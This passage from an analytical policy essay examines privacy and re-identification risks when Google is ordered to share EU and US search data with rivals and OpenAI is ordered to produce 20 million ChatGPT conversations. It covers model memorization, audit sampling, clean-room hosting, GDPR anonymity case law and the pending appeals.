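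If a thief or government obtains the data, people's anonymity depends entirely on what Google removed before sharing it. The most relevant evidence is therefore the intruder test in which d'Entremont and colleagues identified slightly under one person in 1,000. A thief with 13 months of data and a better model might identify a larger share.

### Models that repeat what they learned

A recipient can also expose someone without anyone trying to identify them. Suppose the recipient trains an autocomplete model, which the contract allows. If the model has memorized the teacher's query, someone who types "wheelchair teacher" might see "discrimination claim leuven" as a suggestion. If that person is one of her colleagues, the suggestion could be enough to identify her.

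The risk depends on what the model produces. A model that only ranks web pages can hardly repeat a query from its training data, but one that writes suggestions can. A general-purpose chatbot would be riskier still because users can ask it about anything, so the ban on training such models removes the riskiest case.

For the models it allows, the Commission relies on testing before release. Testers can type the beginnings of many queries from the data and check whether the model completes them word for word. This finds queries that the model repeats easily, but it can't prove that no other prompt would make the model repeat one. The recipient also has to decide which repeated queries matter. Suggesting "weather leuven" is harmless even if that query was in the data. A simple filter for names and addresses would miss the teacher's query, because it contains neither.

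Deleting the data after 13 months does not remove what a model has memorized from it. Differentially private training would reduce memorization, but the model would learn little from the rare queries that rivals want.

### Whether anyone would notice

Most of the steps a language model takes to identify someone, such as summarizing text and searching the web, look like ordinary work at a search company. A recipient's engineers are allowed to have a model summarize what a query is about, group queries with similar meanings to improve suggestions, and open web pages to decide which to add to the index.

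The contract forbids researchers from using similarity between queries to work out which ones the same person typed. But a program that compares all of one day's queries from the Leuven area might be doing that or looking for alternative spellings. The audit log would show that the program ran, but often not why.

Some misuse would be easier to recognize. An auditor might notice a table with one row per person, a series of web searches for people's names, or an employee who repeatedly opened the same few records. If the auditor checks 1,000 random entries from a recipient's log of a million, the chance of seeing such signs depends on how many entries contain them.

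| Improper entries in the log | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

An employee who looks up one former teacher would leave about as many entries as the first row shows, and a product team that uses the data every day would leave at least as many as the last row shows. An auditor whose sample included an improper entry would still have to recognize it. A recipient could improve the odds of catching misuse by having software check every entry for warning signs instead of relying on a sample.

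The audits are also narrow in scope. Auditors inspect the separate environment and the people who work with it, but they must leave out departments without access as long as the recipient can show that the separation holds. If a list of names had already reached the advertising department, the auditors would not look for it there. Recipients need to keep logs for only a year, so an investigator who learned of a leak after that might be unable to trace it.

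Alphabet seems right that it could not reliably detect a breach by an employee who makes a few searches. But it underestimates the chance of detecting a product built on the data, which would leave thousands of log entries, involve several people and have to be hidden from auditors year after year.

There is hardly any experience to judge this by. Google's earlier contract also forbade re-identification, but it had only one licensee. Recipients will probably get the first data under the new terms in early 2027. Even several years without a known breach would be hard to interpret, because breaches could go unnoticed.

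### Keeping the data on the holder's machines

A holder can also let others use a log without giving them a copy. The recipient writes a program, and the holder checks it and runs it on its own computers. The holder then checks the results and sends only those to the recipient. A rival search company might ask for a list of popular web pages missing from its index, or for a model that ranks pages better.

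The former pupil would then never see the teacher's query, a product team could not combine the log with its own data, and a thief would find no copy of the log at the rival. But the results can still identify people, because a recipient could compare overlapping counts, and a trained model can repeat queries no matter where it was trained. Someone therefore has to check everything before it leaves, which takes time.

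During the Google case, the Commission gave Alphabet's outside lawyers controlled access to evidence. In April 2026 it let them examine the evidence in a data room at its offices and write a report under set rules. They started on April 20 and finished a report on April 27. The Commission found that the report broke the rules and kept the room open for another three days.

The Commission had a worse experience as a user. On March 26, 2025, it asked Alphabet for a week of Irish search data. It got access on July 1, more than three months later, and found inconsistencies in the data. Alphabet supplied a new version on September 12. In March 2026, while the Commission's experts were waiting for test data, Alphabet said its cloud environment had reached the maximum number of accounts.

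Because of these problems, the Commission rejected a proposal from its public consultation to let rivals use the data only in an environment run by Alphabet. The Commission's experience is a good reason not to let a company control its competitors' access, since the company gains from delay. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a neutral organization ran the environment.

A rival would also have to show its programs to whoever checks them. When Alphabet suggested separate datasets for different uses, the Commission objected that rivals would have to reveal sensitive business plans to Alphabet in the hope of getting a suitable file, and programs would reveal even more than such requests. A neutral host would solve this problem too, but it would need enough staff to review the programs and enough computing power to run them. Google's earlier dataset of totals already had about 30 billion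 rows a quarter, and search companies retrain their models often.

The newsletter digidata proposes letting rivals copy common queries but not riskier ones. This would reduce the work for such a host, but work on rare queries, which matters most to rivals, would still have to happen on the host's machines.

The Commission's separate environment is a compromise in which the recipient holds a copy of the data and controls its own programs, while contracts and audits are meant to make it behave roughly as if the data were on someone else's computers. Letting the recipient use the data only on a neutral host's machines would better protect people from employees, product teams and thieves. It would not protect them any better than the present terms do from a model that repeats its training data.

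### Who checks Google's figures

The audits apply only to the companies that receive the data. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's policy manager, Aurélien Mähl, complained about this in a podcast interview in October. Google reports how much data its filters remove and what the sharing costs, and its costs determine the price. Mähl said that no outside auditor checks either figure, while recipients face "pretty stringent auditing requirements".

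DuckDuckGo would gain from cheaper and more complete data, but Google has a reason not to provide it. Wolters Kluwer's commentary points out that Google is allowed to charge little more than its costs, so it earns almost nothing from the sharing and has strong reason to delay it or make the data less useful.

The complaint is only partly right. The Commission may audit Google's costs. Google must also tell the Commission which software it uses to detect names and addresses, with what settings and why. Every three months, Google must tell recipients how well this software performed and what share of the queries each step removed or altered. But Google itself produces all the figures on its filters, and a power to audit is weaker than a required yearly audit.

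Outsiders can't easily check the figures. Francis and Dewes, for example, could only estimate how much Google's earlier dataset left out. The Commission had access to some of the underlying data in 2025. It says that it found inconsistencies in Alphabet's statistics and that Alphabet did not address all of them, even after the Commission raised them again.

An outside audit of the filters would also protect the people who search. Rivals have a reason to complain if the software removes too much, but little reason to object if it misses names and lets revealing queries through, because they then receive more data than they should.

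The US committee could become a permanent outside check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) recommends that it work like a small technical organization, with experts in software, AI, privacy, security, business and law. It also recommends a predictable yearly budget, because asking for money case by case could delay the committee's work.

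## What regulators and courts require when they order sharing

A company that shares a log voluntarily can choose the recipients, withhold anything it considers too risky to share, and stop if something goes wrong. When a law, regulator or court orders the sharing, the authority makes most of these decisions. The company may not want the recipients to have the data, and the people in the log have no say.

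### How an order changes the incentives

Google users in the EU can't keep their searches out of the data Google shares, except by using another search engine. According to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), Google objects that the EU's requirements lack adequate safeguards and that data would be shared without users' knowledge or consent. But EU privacy law doesn't require consent for sharing anonymous data, so the objection about consent matters only if the data are not really anonymous.

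A company that shares data voluntarily usually wants the data to be useful and loses its users' trust if it protects them badly, but a company forced to share with competitors loses nothing if the data are useless, and may even gain. Google's first European dataset left out nearly all rare queries, and PPC Land reports that a full quarter of it cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Google's strict threshold also protected people with unusual queries, so this doesn't prove that it wanted the program to fail. A regulator can't easily tell whether a company set a high threshold to protect users or to obstruct sharing.

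Recipients get more useful data when the holder removes less, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on strangers. A company's interest can also change depending on whether it is receiving data or handing it over. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), an article in The News International, reports that OpenAI could receive Google's search data in Europe. In New York, OpenAI cited its users' privacy when it fought an order to hand over their chats.

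The regulator or court that ordered the sharing is then responsible for protecting the people in the log. It can vet recipients, order audits, change the rules or halt the sharing. A holder acting alone could do these things only through its own contracts. But the authority also wants its order to succeed, and it may have a deadline.

The European Commission had six months to specify how Google must share search data. In May 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked it to leave anonymization out of the decision because there was too little time to develop a robust method. In June, Alphabet proposed 60 days of development with an advisory privacy panel, then 30 days of independent testing, after which the Commission could reopen the case and make the result binding. The Commission refused, saying that the law allows no exception to the six-month limit and that reopening a case to gain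 time would abuse the process.

Independent testing before the decision would have been useful, even though Alphabet would have benefited from a delay and had already had more than two years to improve its dataset. The first independent evaluations appeared in November, four months after the Commission chose its method but before any rival was due to receive the full data.

### What the law means by anonymous

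The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a court considers all the means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. A log's legal status can therefore change even if nobody alters the log. If a language model can identify people for a few euros when the same work once took an investigator a week, data that were anonymous may become personal data.

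In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal data for one holder but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the agency could match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

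The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the writers, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, even though they still were for the agency. CIPL calls this a "relative, recipient-focused approach". But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it could not avoid that duty by arguing that Deloitte could not identify them.

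Under this ruling, Google's ability to look up which account made each search does not by itself make the shared file personal data for a rival. A court would have to consider what the rival knows and can do. A small search engine with few users might be unable to identify anyone, while a large company with its own logs and a strong model might succeed with the same file. Since the Commission requires the same alterations for every recipient, they have to prevent even the most capable one from identifying people.

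The court also repeated an earlier test, under which people are not identifiable if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because the law prohibits identification or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The Commission and Alphabet disagree about whether a contract can count in the same way as a legal prohibition.

Under California's privacy law, a company can treat data as de-identified only if it takes reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking them to a person, publicly commits not to re-identify them, and requires recipients by contract to follow the same rules. Because the public commitment and the contract are part of the definition, the newsletter digidata's objection that truly anonymous data should not need a contract would carry little weight in California.

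### Whose data Google must anonymize

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must anonymize any query, click or view data that are personal. Recital 61, in the law's explanatory preamble, adds that Google should protect its users' personal data "without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data", as Wolters Kluwer quotes it.

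Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act covers any personal data and doesn't mention the usefulness of the shared data. Recital 61 does mention usefulness, and it refers only to the personal data of end users, the people who search. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article, so much of the legal dispute is about how far Recital 61 can narrow Article 6(11).

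The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft joint guidelines on such sharing in October 2025. Under the draft, Google has to anonymize only the searcher's data. If several methods would work, it should choose the one that keeps the data most useful. It must alter the data itself, and can then use contracts and other measures to reduce the remaining risk.

Under the GDPR, the recipient of a query that contains a person's name becomes responsible for that person's data. So if a colleague searches for a teacher by name, Google must hide the colleague's identity but may leave the teacher's name in the query.

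Someone who searches for their own name is both the searcher, whose data Google must anonymize, and the person searched for, whose data Google may leave in. The Commission's rule removes most such cases because it excludes any name that 50 or fewer users have searched for, whether or not the name is the searcher's own.

Alphabet disagrees with the Commission's reading and says identification must be practically impossible before the data leave Google. It commissioned legal opinions, dated November 2024 and March 2026, to support this view. One of its arguments is that a breach of contract could turn supposedly anonymous data back into personal data, leaving their legal status unclear.

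Wolters Kluwer's commentator, who welcomes much of the final decision, shares part of Alphabet's concern. The commentator thinks the GDPR sets the only standard for anonymity in EU law. If the Digital Markets Act had a lower standard, lawmakers could weaken a fundamental right whenever they considered another interest important enough. The commentator thinks the final measures are more likely to meet the GDPR standard than the draft was, but is not sure they do.

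### The privacy regulators' letter

The Board's chair, Talus (2026), sent 33 comments on the draft to the Commission on May 5. The letter follows the joint guidelines on the two main points: whose data Google must anonymize and whether contracts can help.

Talus asked the Commission to state that technical measures play a prominent role, and the final decision does so. The draft had said that technical measures would reduce the risk to a "residual level", with contracts addressing the remaining risk. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final version drops this phrase and presents both technical and contractual measures as making the risk insignificant. The new wording suggests less reliance on contracts, but only the stronger technical measures can reduce that reliance.

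The Commission does not seem to have adopted all of the Board's suggestions. According to Rijo, the Board called click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it. The final order removes exact times and limits device types to three, as the Board asked, but published accounts of the order don't mention noise.

Noise could have made it harder to match a search to a visit in a website's own records, as in Olejnik's example of the clinic. If Google randomly left out some clicks and added others, a matching visit would be weaker evidence of who had searched. But the click data would also be a less reliable guide to which results people found useful, which is a large part of what rivals want to learn.

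Talus warned that the same measures might not be enough in other cases, and this applies to chat logs too. When a company hands over chats in an ordinary lawsuit, no binding EU act backs the terms that the recipients accept. The letter also leaves national privacy regulators free to investigate Google or any recipient.

Peter Craddock, a technology lawyer in Brussels, called the letter "a careful yet awkward attempt to comfort the Commission". He argues that it conflicts with the Board's own anonymization guidelines, which the Board opened for consultation on July 8, two months after sending the letter. The disagreement concerns whose data must be anonymous and which measures are enough. On the first point, he accuses the Board of adding words to Article 6(11) based on a questionable reading of Recital 61.

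As a partial answer, the Board doesn't claim that people named in queries are anonymous, and says the GDPR still protects them. Its position on contracts is harder to reconcile with a single standard. A binding act makes a contract easier to enforce and harder to abandon, but if the contract is what makes a query anonymous, the same query would be personal data under a weaker contract.

### The July decision and Google's appeal

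On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued a decision explaining how Google must comply with the law. The Commission imposed no fine because it did not accuse Google of a breach. Sharing must begin in January 2027, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

PPC Land reports that the decision treats Google's chatbot, Gemini, as another way of using Google Search but leaves the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. Google therefore doesn't yet have to share what people type into Gemini. If the Commission extends the order to that data, it will need new tests, because one long message to a chatbot can reveal as much as months of searches.

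On September 29, Google appealed to the EU's General Court. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google challenged both this order and one on its Android operating system, arguing that they would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks. Schwartz quotes Google as saying that it would have to share "people's private search history", which is misleading because the order breaks up each person's history.

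An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked the court for a suspension, The News International reports. To get one, a company normally has to show that it has a serious legal case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final ruling. The court also weighs both sides' interests.

Google's best argument for a suspension is that nobody can take the data back once rivals have copies. But the court usually grants a suspension only if the company asking for it would be harmed, and a privacy breach would mainly harm Google's users. Google could argue that it would lose their trust or reveal commercial secrets, but it would have to show that money could not make up for this later.

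In one early precedent, the president of the EU's General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend a decision that applied the Digital Markets Act to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance (Wolters Kluwer, *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures*). The court did agree to hear ByteDance's appeal faster than usual. The case was not about releasing users' data, so it is weak evidence of how the court will treat harm that can't be undone.

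Google began accepting requests for samples under the order in mid-November, so the court had apparently not suspended it by then. Without a suspension, rivals could have months of data before the court decides the appeal.

The court might also annul the decision without settling whether the data are anonymous. During the proceedings, Alphabet argued that the law does not permit what it called the expropriation of its data. It also alleged gaps in the case file and bias towards the companies that had complained about it. The Commission rejected these arguments, but Alphabet could raise any of them again on appeal. If Google won on procedure alone, the Commission could correct the mistake and order the same method again.

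### The US order to share search data

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. On September 2, 2025, he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including parts of its index of web pages and data on how people use its search engine. The usage data includes the data behind Glue, a system that draws on records of queries, results and clicks. PPC Land reports that Google must provide the data at marginal cost, roughly what it costs to supply one more recipient.

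The order has no equivalent of Recital 61. Mehta left much of the choice of method to the technical committee rather than choosing one like the Commission's. Competitors must also agree to regular audits.

The committee can examine Google's systems before it chooses a method, and it should be able to respond to new attacks without waiting for a two-year review. But until its rules are public, outsiders can't test them as they tested the European ones. If the committee allowed each user's searches to be linked together, the results on AOL's users would apply much more directly than they do in Europe.

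The parties also disagree about what the order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the Justice Department and the states of seeking measures that go beyond what the court intended.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause its search data sharing duties during the appeal. The court refused in May but will let Google ask again once a competitor is set to get access (Perlman, 2026, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*). No rival seems to have been close to receiving the data at that point, so a pause would have protected few people.

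The government has appealed too. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) says antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* says the states want to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones.

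Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself, arguing that competing on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins on that point, the duty to share data will probably end too, regardless of the privacy protections. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9.

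### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. Their cases are grouped with suits by authors. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduces their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million.

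Earlier in the case, in May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. One user asked to join the case to object on privacy grounds, and Wang refused. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended in September.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the full sample, saying more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that seemed relevant. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million conversations.

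OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and Wang refused on December 2. Wang accepted that users have a real privacy interest, but treated it as one factor to weigh against the relevance of the evidence and the burden of producing it. Conversations that don't reproduce an article can still be relevant, because they help show what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with newspapers. Wang relied on three protections: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order would restrict who could see it and for what purpose.

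OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had compared the logs to secretly recorded phone calls, which courts protect more strongly. Stein rejected the comparison because users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the option least intrusive for users. The decision required OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

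Sampling protects people mainly by leaving them out. If the full log held 20 billion conversations, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations would have a 39% chance of at least one appearing in the sample, but only a 9% chance of two or more. The publishers could therefore rarely build a history of one person, even if they could link the conversations.

The sample still contains whole conversations. If it included the one in which the teacher pasted her letter, the sample's small size would no longer protect her, and her privacy would depend on how well OpenAI had de-identified the text. Wang called the de-identification "exhaustive", but the rulings don't give a measured rate of re-identification. Xin and colleagues found that a commercial tool left most of the information in chats intact, although OpenAI's tool may well be better.

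OpenAI's proposal to produce only relevant conversations would have protected far more people, because nobody outside the company would have seen the rest. But it would also have let OpenAI choose much of the evidence against itself. A neutral expert could have searched the full sample for both sides and released only totals and relevant examples. This would have cost more and taken longer, but it would have reduced both users' exposure and OpenAI's control over the evidence.

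The recipients of the ChatGPT logs have little reason to identify users. The publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, and knowing who asked for one adds little to their case. In 2006, New York Times reporters could identify Thelma Arnold because AOL had put its users' search logs on a public website. The protective order limits the ChatGPT logs to use in the lawsuit, so reporters can't do the same with them.

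### What happens if someone is identified

The next table compares the three orders.

| | EU search order | US search order | ChatGPT log order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate queries with results and clicks | Parts of the search index and data on how people search | 20 million whole conversations |
| Recipient | Eligible search engines, including chatbots that search the web | Competitors that qualify under the court's judgment | The publishers' side of the lawsuit, mainly lawyers and experts |
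| Technical change | Google removes user codes and rare terms, and puts users in groups of at least 1,000 | The technical committee helps to decide | OpenAI removes identifying details from a random sample |
| Legal restraint | A contract with terms set by the Commission, and yearly audits | Security standards and regular audits | A protective order that limits access and use |
| Remedy after re-identification | Claims and fines under privacy law, and possible changes to the order | Probably loss of access, and action by the court | Sanctions from the court, including for contempt |

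The teacher would have the clearest rights under the EU order. The Commission makes each recipient legally responsible for any use of personal data that results from breaking the contract. If a recipient identified her, she could complain to a privacy regulator and sue the recipient for compensation. But she would first have to find out that she had been identified, and then show that the recipient had learned about her from Google's data rather than from its own logs.

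An American whose searches went to a competitor could not enforce Mehta's judgment, because only the parties to the case can normally do that. That person might be able to sue under state privacy law, but the result would depend on the state and on what the competitor had promised.

A ChatGPT user would also depend on others to enforce the protective order, but the judge can punish a breach quickly, without waiting for a regulator to open an investigation. If someone noticed, a lawyer who searched the chats for a neighbor's secrets would risk a fine and their career.
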